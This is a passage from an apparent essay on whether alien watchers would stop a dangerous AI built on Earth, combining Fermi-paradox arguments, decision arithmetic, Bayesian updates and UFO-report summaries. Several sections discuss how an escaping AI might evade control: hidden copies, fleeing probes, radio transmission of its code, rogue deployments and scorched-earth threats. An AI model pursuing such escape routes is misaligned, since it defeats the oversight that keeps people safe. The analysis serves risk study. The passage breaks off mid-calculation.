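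Wandel's argument is also much weaker against self-replicating probes, because a civilisation could place one in every system without deciding which ones were worth visiting. A civilisation that spread through the galaxy would then have a machine here whether or not Earth had interested it. It might still have missed us, as Kipping describes models in which settlement spreads unevenly and leaves large empty regions, though he suspects that machines would leave fewer gaps than settlers looking for pleasant planets.

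The fourth view therefore requires only that nobody left a machine here long ago, so it could be true even if we are not alone in the galaxy. We know of no visitors, which fits the view well but is also consistent with a machine that is small or hidden.

### What distant civilisations could still do

A civilisation too far away to save us could still protect itself. If an AI from Earth expands at speed v, a civilisation at distance d could see it coming for

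d/v − d/c

years before it arrived. For the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, and a probe at 0.9 of the speed of light, this is the gap of about 280,000 years mentioned earlier. The discussion under *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* treats it as time to build defences, provided humans have sent a warning.

Faster probes and shorter distances sharply reduce the notice, so the civilisations most in danger would have the least time to prepare. At 0.99 of the speed of light, a civilisation in Andromeda would have about 25,000 years. A civilisation 1,000 light-years from Earth would have about 111 years at 0.9 of the speed of light and only ten at 0.99.

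One commenter pointed out that 280,000 years is only about one round trip across Andromeda at the speed of light, so a civilisation that filled the galaxy would struggle to agree on a plan. The reply was that the warning would reach many places directly, and each could start preparing without waiting for the others. A civilisation might also get no warning before the probes arrived, if humans sent nothing and the AI hid its engineering as it spread.

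The neighbours in the grabby aliens model would be in a much stronger position. An AI that spread from Earth and filled its territory with visible machinery would itself be a grabby civilisation, and would typically expand for hundreds of millions of years before it met another. By then, those neighbours would be about as advanced as physics allows and would hold many galaxies. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether such powers would fight or settle on borders. Either way, the AI would already have taken Earth and every galaxy between Earth and the place where they met.

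## How late an intervention could safely come

A watcher that is already here and willing to stop a dangerous AI still has to weigh the effort it would waste by acting early against the risk of losing to the AI if it acts late. Nobody can measure these factors for an alien civilisation, but simple arithmetic shows which matter most.

### The value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar decision. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in the future. Development can be postponed but not undone, so waiting has value in itself, and a development that looks slightly profitable on average may still be a mistake today. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their 1994 book on investment. A firm that can't recover the money it spends on a factory may do better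 to wait and see what its product will sell for, even if it expects to profit by building now.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the decision-maker expects to learn something and can still act on it afterwards. A watcher would certainly learn something, since seeing what happens would resolve most of its doubts about a young civilisation. Exterminating a civilisation is also about as irreversible as a decision can be, which favours patience. But an escaped AI would be irreversible too, so the chance to act runs out at some point, and the watcher may not know exactly when.

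### A hundred young civilisations

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Of 100 young civilisations, 5 would eventually build a dangerous AI, and each intervention costs the watcher 1 unit whenever it happens. Early prevention everywhere costs 100 units. If the watcher waits, it has to intervene only 5 times, but each late intervention has a chance f of failing, and a failure loses it L units. On average, waiting costs

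5 + 5 × f × L

which is less than 100 only if f × L is below 19.

If an escaped AI would take much of the galaxy, L might be a million units. Waiting then makes sense only if f is below about 1 in 50,000, so an older civilisation that expects to win 99.9% of the time should still act early. But L could be far smaller if the older civilisation can contain an AI it failed to stop, for example by confining it to the solar system.

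| Loss if a late intervention fails (L) | Highest chance of failure at which waiting still wins (f) |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 units | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 units | about 1 in 500 |
| 100 units | 19% |
| less than 19 units | any |

Containment could also fail, so the larger loss remains possible. Suppose guarding a confined AI means a loss of 50 units, and its escape a loss of a million. The AI would have to get past both defences, so neither has to be almost perfect. For a watcher that fails on Earth 1 time in 100, waiting is worth the risk as long as its containment fails less than about 1 time in 540.

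The result also depends on what an intervention costs. If that is C units instead of 1, the condition becomes

f × L < 19 × C

C includes the watcher's effort and whatever it gives up by intervening. A watcher that wants to study young civilisations, or cares about them, might put C at 1,000. With a million units at stake, it could then accept a 1.9% chance of failure.

False alarms lower the limit on f × L only slightly. If 20 of the 100 civilisations eventually look dangerous and the watcher has to intervene in all 20 to catch the 5 that really are, the limit falls from 19 to 16. The watcher therefore doesn't need to be sure that an AI is unaligned before it acts, but it must not overlook one that is.

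As the danger approaches, each further year of waiting becomes harder to justify. Suppose a civilisation on course to build a dangerous AI has a 1% chance each year of giving up the attempt or learning to do it safely. If an intervention uses 1 unit of resources and would almost certainly succeed today, waiting another year saves 0.01 units on average. With a million units at stake, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of failure by less than 1 in 100 million.

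### The watcher's point of no return

People who worry about AI also talk about a point of no return, usually meaning humanity's. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes it as the time after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome. The post distinguishes this from the time when AIs are visibly in charge and the time when everybody is dead. The watcher's point of no return is the moment after which the AI could survive or escape an attempt to stop it. All three of the times in the post could pass before then.

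The watcher has to estimate the last safe moment in advance and leave a margin for error. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, it has to act about eight years before the expected date to keep the chance of being too late below 1 in 50,000. If it can accept a 19% chance of being too late, it can act less than two years before that date. So a watcher with a great deal to lose can wait until the last moment only if it can predict that moment very precisely.

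### What sets the chance of failure

The more access a watcher had to human research, the longer it could safely wait before intervening. Published papers would give it a general idea of progress, but AI companies keep some of their strongest models and best methods secret. Baum and colleagues suggest that the simplest way for aliens to hide would be to observe us from among the asteroids. A watcher there could pick up our radio leakage and perhaps the heat of our data centres, but most of the useful information travels through cables or never leaves a building. It would learn far more from the microscopic machines that Turchin imagines in every room. Even complete access might not let it predict what the next model will do, since AI companies have complete access to their own models and still can't do this reliably. A watcher that has seen other civilisations build AI might understand the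 models better than their makers do, though.

A sudden jump in AI ability would leave less time to react. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own AI models, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), expects that AI systems that had rapidly improved one another could very quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower humanity. The notice the watcher needs depends partly on its distance from Earth. The travel times below are for a craft moving at 1% of the speed of light and exclude time spent speeding up and slowing down.

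| Watcher's position | Delay before it sees events on Earth | Travel time to Earth |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | about 1 second | about 2 minutes |
| Asteroid belt, at twice the Earth–Sun distance from us | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| Near Neptune's orbit | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance | 6 days | 19 months |

If an AI took several years to go from harmless to unstoppable, the watcher could respond in time from any of these places, provided it didn't have to ask for instructions from another star. If the change took a week, the watcher would have to be in the asteroid belt or closer. Software might improve that fast, but an AI that needed factories and spacecraft to resist the watcher would also need time to mine, build and launch. Weapons that could defeat humans might be useless against a civilisation millions of years older.

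Hidden copies are a more serious problem, because an AI is software and can be in many places at once. If the watcher misses one copy in a million and there are 10,000 copies, it has about a 1% chance of missing at least one. That is 500 times the risk it could accept with a million units at stake. At the same error rate, it could accept the risk from only about 19 copies. The watcher could avoid the search by destroying every computer on Earth, but this would do much more damage. A surviving copy would still have to find hardware and rebuild without being noticed, and the watcher could strike again, so the chance of losing the galaxy could be much lower than the chance of missing a copy in the first strike.

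The AI might also leave Earth. If a probe sets out at speed v, and the watcher sends a faster craft after it at speed V following a delay of τ years, the time from the probe's launch until the watcher catches it is

τ × V / (V − v)

If a pursuer moving at 10% of the speed of light left one year after a probe moving at 1%, it would catch the probe about 13 months after the probe's launch. But if the probe travelled at 90% and the pursuer at 99%, the catch would come 11 years after the probe's launch and almost 10 light-years away, well beyond the nearest star. Every extra probe would need its own pursuer, and a small, cold object between the stars might be hard to find. An AI with only human rockets would not get far, since Voyager 1 covers less than four times the distance between the Earth and the Sun in a year. To outrun a watcher, the AI would first have to build a space industry, which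 ought to give the watcher plenty of notice.

Radio would leave the watcher much less time, because the AI could use a large dish that humans had already built, and nothing can overtake a transmission. If anyone within range would run code sent from Earth, the watcher has to act before the AI gains control of a suitable transmitter, which could be years before it could launch a probe. A civilisation that controlled this part of the galaxy would probably know whether any of its neighbours would run such code.

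### How much a head start is worth

Baum and colleagues think that humans would almost certainly lose a fight with aliens who could get here, and the same should be true of an AI that had only our factories to work with. They mention stories in which the stronger side has an unexpected weakness, like the Martians killed by microbes in *The War of the Worlds*, but call such outcomes rather unlikely. However, if L is a million units, the watcher has to be confident that the chance of such an outcome is below 1 in 50,000.

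The advantage could also shrink as the AI grows. A commenter under *Hidden universal expansion* offers a "naive default guess" about how fights between star systems would go. A small probe with the best technology physics allows would defeat a primitive civilisation, but couldn't even make trouble for one with almost equally good technology. A system with an AI and a swarm of collectors around its star would be "unassailable on short timescales", except perhaps to someone who could throw another star at it. This guess depends on technology having a ceiling. If it does, a small watcher needs to act before the AI gets close to it.

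That might still leave the watcher a long time. Humans use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much, so an AI would need around 44 doublings to use all of it. That would take 44 years at one doubling a year, or less than four years at one a month. The AI would become hard to dislodge well before then, but the watcher could have prepared by building its own industry in the solar system. The same commenter thinks that a few thousand tons of observatories and industrial equipment might be enough to win a race against probes that arrived later. An AI on Earth would start with much more than a newly arrived probe, so the watcher might need a larger base.

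Intervening late could also be less attractive because the AI might threaten to destroy what the watcher values. Several commenters debated whether such "scorched earth" threats prevent wars. One pointed out that they don't deter an attacker who only wants to remove a future competitor, because a competitor that wrecks its own resources gives the attacker what it wanted. But they could deter a watcher that wanted to preserve life on Earth, so that watcher would do better to act before the AI could make the threat.

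### The deadline might be too late for humans

If the watcher had a large enough technological lead, it might be able to ignore the AI without endangering itself until the AI began building interstellar probes. By then, the AI could already have killed humanity.

A large technological lead doesn't necessarily make waiting more attractive, because it also makes early action easier. In the condition for waiting, f × L < 19 × C, a civilisation a million years ahead might have a thousandth of the chance of failure (f), but it might also need only a thousandth of the effort to intervene (C). If both fall by the same factor, waiting is no more worthwhile than before. This is a good objection to the idea that intervention would come just before superintelligence.

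Better technology favours delay mainly when acting early has drawbacks that the technology can't reduce. For example, a watcher studying us would lose information by acting early, so it might let events continue past our extinction. A watcher that hesitates because it cares about us would count our deaths as a loss, so it would have to act before the AI could kill us. A very late deadline is therefore most plausible for a watcher that is curious about humanity but doesn't care much about it.

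### Whether the danger is close in late 2026

Forecasters moved their dates years earlier during 2026, although the milestones they were predicting differ. At the start of the year, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected superintelligence around 2034. By November, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main reason for the shift was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic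 was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely thanks to AI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. Mother Jones reports that even the people most worried about AI mostly expect extreme disasters to be a few years away, not a few months.

A watcher would care more about whether an AI could survive an attack, and there is little sign of that yet. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026)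 summarises an earlier METR study, which found that AI agents in February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, outside their developers' control, but could not have made them very robust. The warning signs have grown since then. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Still, none of these systems has a way to leave Earth. A watcher confident that it could win late could reasonably keep waiting. But one that had a million units to lose, and whose estimates were typically off by two years, would have to act now if it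 expected its point of no return before about 2035.

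## What we should expect to see under each view

The four views differ mainly over what happens once a dangerous AI exists, which nobody has seen yet. Our only evidence so far is that we see no engineering in the sky and that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has interfered on Earth. This evidence counts against some versions of the four views and hardly affects others.

### Runaway AIs in the sky

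If unaligned AIs arise often and nobody stops them, some should have reached us or be visible from here. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, points out that this could be true even if advanced species have no wish to expand, because they could carelessly build a superintelligence that expands. Olson thinks such accidents could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe.

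An AI that could fill one galaxy could probably reach the next, so Olson thinks astronomers are more likely to see a growing region of altered galaxies than a single one. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) concludes that any such regions we can see should be very far away, with edges moving at a moderate fraction of the speed of light. Nobody has found such a region. Ivliev describes the G-HAT survey, which searched infrared data from the WISE space telescope for galaxies turning much of their starlight into waste heat and found no obvious case.

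In a 2020 talk, the economist James Miller concluded that paperclip maximisers are unlikely to be a major reason why we see no other civilisations. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* reaches a similar conclusion. Miller made an exception for any maximisers that expand at the speed of light, according to *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means* (2020), a blog account of the talk that he checked.

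An AI could expand somewhat slower than light and still leave us little to see. Suppose we see an expansion begin 3 billion light-years away. By the time that light reaches us, ships travelling at 90% of the speed of light have covered 90% of the distance, so the frontier is only 300 million light-years from us. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, finds that we might see no civilisations beyond the Milky Way even if expanding ones already fill a substantial fraction of the universe.

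The lack of any sign of alien activity is stronger evidence about our own galaxy than about others. Even slow probes have had time to cross the Milky Way, and a machine that tried to gather as much matter as possible would very probably have used the asteroids. So either no such machine arose in our galaxy long ago, or something stopped it.

Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, apply similar reasoning to attempts at building a friendly AI, one that shares its makers' values. In the passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, they take the absence of traces as evidence that civilisations have not repeatedly tried this and failed. This could be mildly encouraging, because we would see no traces of failure if alignment usually worked, but we would also see none if nobody had tried. If older civilisations stop failed AIs before they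 spread, thousands of attempts could have failed without leaving a trace, so anyone who believes in such policing can't use the absence of traces as evidence that alignment is easy.

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller argues that the danger from AI and the great filter are anti-correlated, because a filter that stops nearly everyone from spreading makes it less likely that AIs destroy their makers and then spread. Miller concludes that we should possibly be more optimistic if we have convincing evidence for both dangers than if we have it for only one.

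### What could explain the silence

The silence might not need a special explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that once we account for our scientific uncertainty, being alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe, was never very unlikely. They also point out that any other explanation would have to apply to almost every civilisation, because even if 99% destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would be enough to create the paradox.

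The explanation that unfriendly AIs break down by themselves has trouble meeting this standard. In *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, Raiden (2016) suggests that many unfriendly AIs might be unstable, for example because their goals contradict each other or change when the AI examines them. Such an AI might become powerful enough to destroy its makers and then destroy itself. Turchin replied in the discussion that an unstable AI could release self-replicating probes before it broke down, and that it was implausible that all of 100,000 AIs would fail before doing so. Raiden found that less implausible, because an unstable AI might become more unstable with every improvement and never manage to build probes.

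Policing could be more reliable, because a power that stops AIs on purpose can learn from its mistakes and pursue the ones that get away. But it would still have to stop nearly all of them. If 100,000 dangerous AIs had arisen in its territory and it missed one in a thousand, 100 would have escaped.

A larger problem is that policing can explain the silence only in the region the police control. A power that controls the Milky Way can't have stopped AIs in galaxies a billion light-years away, yet astronomers see no signs of engineering there either. Something else must explain the silence in those galaxies, such as the rarity of civilisations or the speed of their expansion. If rarity explains it, then rarity probably explains the silence here too. The empty sky is therefore little evidence of policing, though policing might still be happening.

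Vladimir Nesov, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, raises another objection. A civilisation that prevents others from using the stars could use them itself, but apparently doesn't, so either it leaves them unused or it falsifies what we see. The theory therefore assumes both that somebody polices the galaxy and that they don't want its resources. If only one powerful civilisation in ten would leave the stars unused, the theory is ten times less likely than it first seemed.

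However, the two assumptions may be related. A civilisation with a rule against large visible changes, like the one in Hanson's account of UFOs, would have the same reason to leave the stars alone as to stop an AI from using them. This reasonably answers the first half of Nesov's objection. The idea that the sky is being falsified is much harder to defend. Someone would have to fake consistent observations for every telescope we build, and we would then have no reason to trust any of the astronomy in the argument, including the age of the galaxy.

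The last possibility is that AIs expand without being conspicuous. Ivliev's paper of June 2026 calls its version the "quiet expansion filter". Civilisations rarely survive long enough to run a self-extending industry in space with AI, and those that do spread through small probes that hibernate for long periods, produce little heat and avoid living worlds. Ivliev gives four possible reasons why we have found no such probes:

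- no civilisation of this kind arose close enough to reach us;
- they spread much more thinly than we would expect;
- they are here, but our instruments can't detect them;
- every civilisation that could send probes has a rule against it.

Ivliev prefers the first because it doesn't require secrecy or perfect agreement. In this theory, civilisations stay quiet out of caution and a wish to preserve life, which suits an old civilisation better than a runaway AI. A paperclip maximiser would have no wish to preserve life, although it might keep quiet for a while if it feared being policed.

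*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) assumes that old societies or super-AIs exist and examines what our observations imply about them. For example, they are apparently not utilitarians, because utilitarians would have colonised Earth or intervened to reduce the suffering here. And if a method of building AI could produce a machine that visibly uses the Milky Way as a resource, the absence of such machines is evidence that the method doesn't work. This second inference fails if somebody is stopping the machines, because the method might then work very well, as we could soon discover.

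### An example for Earth

The views also make predictions about Earth, and most of them are the same until somebody builds a dangerous AI.

| View | What we should see before a dangerous AI exists | What we should see once it can escape |
|---|---|---|
| They would stop it early | Interference, or no humans at all | No such AI gets built |
| They would wait | Nothing unusual | An intervention, if anyone survives to see it |
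| They would let it happen | Nothing unusual | No intervention |
| Nobody is close enough | Nothing unusual | No intervention |

We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much the absence of interference should change our minds. Suppose we start with a 1% chance that there are watchers who act late, a 1% chance that there are watchers who act early, and a 98% chance that nobody would act, either because nobody is here or because those who are here don't mind. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each of these priors by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing what we see if that hypothesis is true, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

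Let the likelihood of no intervention so far be 0.9 for late watchers, who might by now have shown themselves for some other reason, 0 for early watchers, and 1 if nobody would act. The probability of late watchers is then

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.9%

Now suppose somebody has built a dangerous AI and nobody has opposed it. If late watchers exist, they might allow this 5% of the time, through error or a change of mind. Updating from the original priors, we get a probability of about 0.05% that they exist.

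| Hypothesis | Prior | After no intervention so far | After a dangerous AI exists unopposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchers who act late | 1% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Watchers who act early | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody who would act | 98% | 99.1% | 99.95% |

The quiet so far is barely evidence for or against watchers who are waiting. It nearly rules out watchers who act early, but giving the quiet a likelihood of exactly 0 if such watchers exist is too strict, since they could have overlooked us or interfered without our noticing. With a likelihood of 0.01, the probability of such watchers would be about 0.01%.

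The waiting hypothesis predicts that nobody will be allowed to build an AI that could escape, and that prediction could fail. The hypothesis may still look unfalsifiable, because it fits everything we have seen and would have fitted the evidence just as well a century ago. Its defenders can always say the real deadline is later, which makes the prediction hard to test. When an AI can do all human research, they can say the watchers are waiting for it to build factories, and when it has factories, for it to launch a probe.

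The late-watchers hypothesis predicts nothing if its defenders move the deadline every time, but they could make it testable by naming their milestones in advance. Suppose they name five, give each an equal chance of triggering the intervention, and put the total at 95%. Each milestone that passes without an intervention then eliminates 19 percentage points of that total. After four, the likelihood of having seen no intervention if late watchers exist is 0.24, and the probability that they exist has slowly fallen from 1% to about 0.24%.

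A single open intervention would be much stronger evidence than any length of time without one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that late watchers would intervene in a way that we survived and recognised, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that we would imagine such an intervention if there were no watchers. Seeing one would then raise the probability of late watchers from 1% to about 98%.

We can't use any of these observations to distinguish a solar system with no watchers from one whose watchers would let humanity build the AI. To do that, we would have to find the watchers or their machines. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and other places where a small object could survive for a very long time. Finding a working machine there would refute the view that nobody is close enough to intervene, but we would still not know what it would do.

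### Interventions that leave no witnesses

An intervention that destroyed us would leave nobody to record it, so we could never find one in our own past. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories have anyone in them to look back. Our survival may still be evidence about how likely such interventions are.

Our survival so far is some evidence against watchers who destroy civilisations early. Suppose 200 planets produce young civilisations. On 100 of them, watchers destroy half of the civilisations before they invent computers. The other 100 planets have no watchers. Of the 150 civilisations that invent computers, 50 have watchers, so a civilisation that has computers but doesn't know whether it has watchers should lower the probability from one in two to one in three. Survival is no evidence against watchers who wait until superintelligence, because no civilisation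 at our stage has reached that point.

The answer is less clear if watchers are either everywhere or nowhere, because we then have to compare whole universes. If the two are equally likely to begin with, a universe with watchers contains 100 civilisations with computers and a universe without them contains 200. Philosophers have two standard rules for this situation:

- The *self-indication assumption* favours universes in proportion to how many observers like us they contain. It again puts the chance of watchers at one in three.
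- The *self-sampling assumption* has us reason as if we were a random observer from whichever universe is real. If we count only civilisations with computers, it leaves the chance at one in two, because all of them have survived in either universe.

Vinding thinks selection effects of this kind favour quiet expansionists, who let life arise in their territory, over grabby ones, who don't. Suppose that in one possible universe all expansionists are grabby and 10 civilisations like ours arise, while in another all are quiet and 1,000 arise. If the two universes started out equally likely, the self-indication assumption makes the quiet one about 99% likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, they stay equally likely. But if a single universe has 10 such civilisations in unclaimed space and 1,000 in quiet territory, the self-sampling assumption also implies that we are probably in quiet territory.

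The same reasoning favours powers that act late. A power that eliminated young civilisations before they had computers would have very few observers like us in its territory, while one that waited would have many. So if we are in anyone's territory, it probably belongs to a power that either waits or doesn't intervene.

Vinding cautions that such arguments are notoriously hard to interpret and that this one compares only two simple models. Both could be wrong, for instance because large-scale expansion is impossible. He later added that the self-indication assumption also favours quiet expansionists over a universe where civilisations are too rare to meet, plausibly by orders of magnitude, but he doesn't claim that the assumption is correct. Its critics would object that giving more weight to theories with more observers can outweigh almost any evidence from astronomy, and would favour a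 still more crowded universe over Vinding's.

One objection is that quiet expansionists don't explain why humans appeared so early, as the grabby aliens model is meant to. Vinding answers that we may not be early, and that quiet expansionists might stop new life from arising once they met a rival, which would create the same kind of deadline. Another objection is that if grabby civilisations simulate enough histories like ours, most observers like us could be in their simulations. Vinding thinks either kind of civilisation could simulate more observers like us, since quiet ones might be older and more interested in simulating potential rivals.

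A third objection, which matters more for AI, is that if quiet territory contains millions of inhabited planets, its rulers value each one less and may give it less attention. A reader of Vinding's argument compared this to a nature reserve, which is larger than a zoo but less closely guarded. Assuming more inhabited planets makes it more likely that we have watchers, but it also makes us less confident that they are watching Earth closely enough to stop an AI in time.

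### Vinding's estimate for aliens near Earth

Vinding also tries to estimate the probability of aliens on or around Earth without relying on selection effects. He gives a 10% chance that at least one advanced civilisation could have reached us by now if it had wanted to and, if one could have, a 10% chance that it is here, which makes a prior of 1%. To check the second figure, he asks how likely humans would be to keep probes around other planets with life if we could, and thinks 10% sounds reasonable. He accepts that others could defend priors a few orders of magnitude lower.

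If aliens are here, he gives a 10% chance that they would leave no trace, a 30% chance that we would see them occasionally, and a 60% chance that they would be clearly visible. He also assumes that without aliens, there would be a 98% chance of seeing no truly unusual UFOs. If we have in fact seen none, the probability that aliens are here is

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.1%

Vinding thinks our evidence looks more like occasional sightings of truly unusual UFOs, and he finds it hard to explain some military reports as birds, balloons or drones. He estimates a 1.5% chance that such sightings would occur if aliens weren't here, for example because of secret human aircraft. On those numbers, the probability that aliens are here rises to about 17%. If the 1.5% were 15% instead, that probability would be only 2%.

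These figures are for aliens of any kind, and only some of them would want to stop an AI. The 1% prior for late watchers in the example above is therefore high by Vinding's standards, even though he is more open to the idea of nearby aliens than most writers on the subject.

### UFO reports

Official investigators have found nothing to support the higher figure. In 2023 a NASA panel found no reason to conclude that existing reports had an extraterrestrial source, and complained about the quality of the data. Tucker (2024), in *Pentagon report*, says a US defence department review of decades of sightings found no evidence of aliens.

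The department's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) now runs its investigations. MeriTalk's *AARO Expands Analytic Capabilities to Improve UAP Case Resolution* summarises the office's latest annual report, published in July 2026 and covering the year to May 2025. AARO received 319 new reports and resolved 370 cases, including older ones. It attributed 238 of these to sunlight reflecting off satellites, using new modelling tools that also helped it explain many sightings it previously couldn't. None of the resolved cases provided evidence of breakthrough technology. AARO set aside another 191 reports because it had too little information.

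The unresolved cases are hard to interpret. In one, US Navy personnel reported about 100 objects in the air off the Virginia coast, along with two vessels that were probably uncrewed. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes AARO's complaint about a lack of "timely and actionable sensor data". A case may remain unresolved only because nobody recorded good data, and the satellite reflections show that a large group of puzzling reports can have an ordinary explanation.

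The Pentagon has also been publishing old files, some from the late 1940s, according to ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026). By August there had been five releases, according to *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026), and AARO still said it had no verifiable evidence that any case involved extraterrestrial beings or technology. CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* describes a contractor's plans, included in a later batch, for an underground vault to hold "exotic material or tissue". The contractor was still looking for the material, so the plans don't show that anyone had found it.

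If aliens are hiding, it is no surprise that officials haven't found them. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues that academics dismiss the idea of aliens on Earth too quickly, partly because they overlook motives for hiding, such as gathering information. This is a fair reason to keep the possibility open, but it doesn't make unexplained reports evidence, because people would almost certainly report puzzling things in the sky whether or not aliens were here. If so, we learn only that no aliens are clearly visible, which lowers Vinding's 1% to about 0.4%.

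Even good evidence of alien craft would not show that the aliens cared about AI. Vinding suggests comparing his theory with reports from nuclear missile officers that UFOs interfered with their weapons, since aliens who were watching us for information might try to prevent our self-destruction. The equivalent for AI would be growing numbers of unexplained objects near data centres and chip factories as AI improved. Nobody seems to have checked for this pattern, and it could easily appear without any aliens, because new data centres attract attention, cameras and drones.

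### Hidden interference with AI research

If a watcher were secretly steering AI research instead of waiting, the results would look much like ordinary failures, since training runs crash and chips make rare errors anyway. Engineers would look for a bug and, if they didn't find one, change the design and try again.

Statistics could reveal a clumsy watcher. Suppose one large training run in ten normally fails, and interference raises this to one in five. An investigator would need records of about 70 runs to have a good chance of noticing the difference. But the investigator would have to know the normal rate. If the watcher had been interfering from the start, the higher rate would look normal, and we might conclude that some kinds of AI are very hard to build.

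A better test would compare projects that are equally difficult but not equally dangerous. Ordinary bugs don't depend on whether an AI could escape, so they would be a poor explanation if dangerous projects kept failing while similar harmless ones succeeded, in rival companies and countries that shared no equipment or staff. Human sabotage would still be a better explanation than aliens until investigators had ruled it out. A watcher that knew about the test could also hide the pattern by making some harmless projects fail.

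The speed of AI progress is some evidence against a watcher trying to keep humans from getting close to superintelligence, since forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier during 2026. A watcher could instead be steering researchers towards safer designs without slowing them down. We would then see AI safety research going better than expected and would have no obvious reason to suspect outside help.

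## What an intervention would mean for humanity

Aliens could stop a dangerous AI and still do us great harm, though people who expect them to step in often treat this as good news. Miller and Turchin admit in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* that they don't know whether aliens would use "peaceful means or total annihilation". The possible interventions range from ones we might never notice to ones that would wipe us out, and how likely each is depends heavily on the aliens' motive.

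### From hidden sabotage to destruction

The mildest intervention is hidden sabotage. A watcher might choose it to keep studying us, or to avoid revealing itself to somebody else. Nobody would have to die, and humans would go on running their own affairs. But we would lose whatever a well-made superintelligence could have given us, such as cures for diseases. Late sabotage could also do a lot of damage if removing every copy of the AI meant disabling the computers that hospitals, power grids and food supplies depend on.

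A watcher that cared about us and didn't mind being seen could warn us openly, but we might not believe it. Baum and colleagues describe a message that nobody can decode for certain, so people disagree about whether contact has happened, and the turmoil could cancel out the benefits. A warning to stop building AI would be especially easy to doubt, because every company and government would suspect a rival of faking it. The watcher could prove the warning was real by doing something no human could fake, such as moving an asteroid on a date it had announced, but proof that aliens are here might demoralise or destabilise society.

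Help with alignment could be the best outcome. It might come from a watcher that values everyone's welfare, or from one that wants a cooperative superintelligence here, as Bostrom thinks a cosmic host might. But accepting help would be dangerous, because an attack could look the same. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, examines the possibility that an alien message describes an AI designed to replicate itself. *Could a single alien message destroy us?*, a video script first drafted by Matthew Barnett, warns that merely listening might put humanity at risk of extinction.

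Miller and Turchin would normally ignore alien signals too, except when we are about to build an unaligned superintelligence. They credit the argument to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. If our own AI is going to kill us, we lose little by trusting aliens who might have solved alignment. Someone who thinks our AI has a 90% chance of destroying us should follow the aliens' instructions if there is more than a 10% chance that the result would treat us well, while someone who puts the danger at 10% would need to be more than 90% sure of the aliens. A watcher already in the solar system would have less need to trick us, since it could probably take over Earth without doing so.

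Permanent supervision would suit a power that tolerates life but not rivals, or one that wants to protect the galaxy's raw materials. We would survive, perhaps comfortably, but it would decide what we could research and where we could go. Baum and colleagues imagine aliens who absorb us into their economy as customers, miners or pets, and they think this could be harmful or beneficial, depending on the methods. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that giving up superintelligence forever would be a catastrophe, because unaided human minds would waste most of what the future could offer, though someone who cares mainly about the people alive today might see the same outcome as a rescue.

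A watcher that cares only about its own safety would most likely destroy humanity. If it destroyed only the AI, the people who know how to build another would still be there, and it would have to supervise them for as long as they lasted. Killing everyone would remove both the risk of another AI and the need for supervision. The universalist watcher that Baum and colleagues describe might reluctantly do the same.

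Sabotage and warnings could take years to work, so a watcher that waited until the AI was about to escape might have only violent methods left. That is bad news for us, because the argument best fits the lack of any interference so far if watchers intervene late.

### Why this is little reason to relax about AI risk

Suppose there is a 1% chance that watchers are here. If they are, there is a 50% chance that they would act against a dangerous AI, and if they acted, an 80% chance that they would succeed. Finally, suppose that humans would fare well in 30% of the successful interventions. The probability that watchers would rescue us is then

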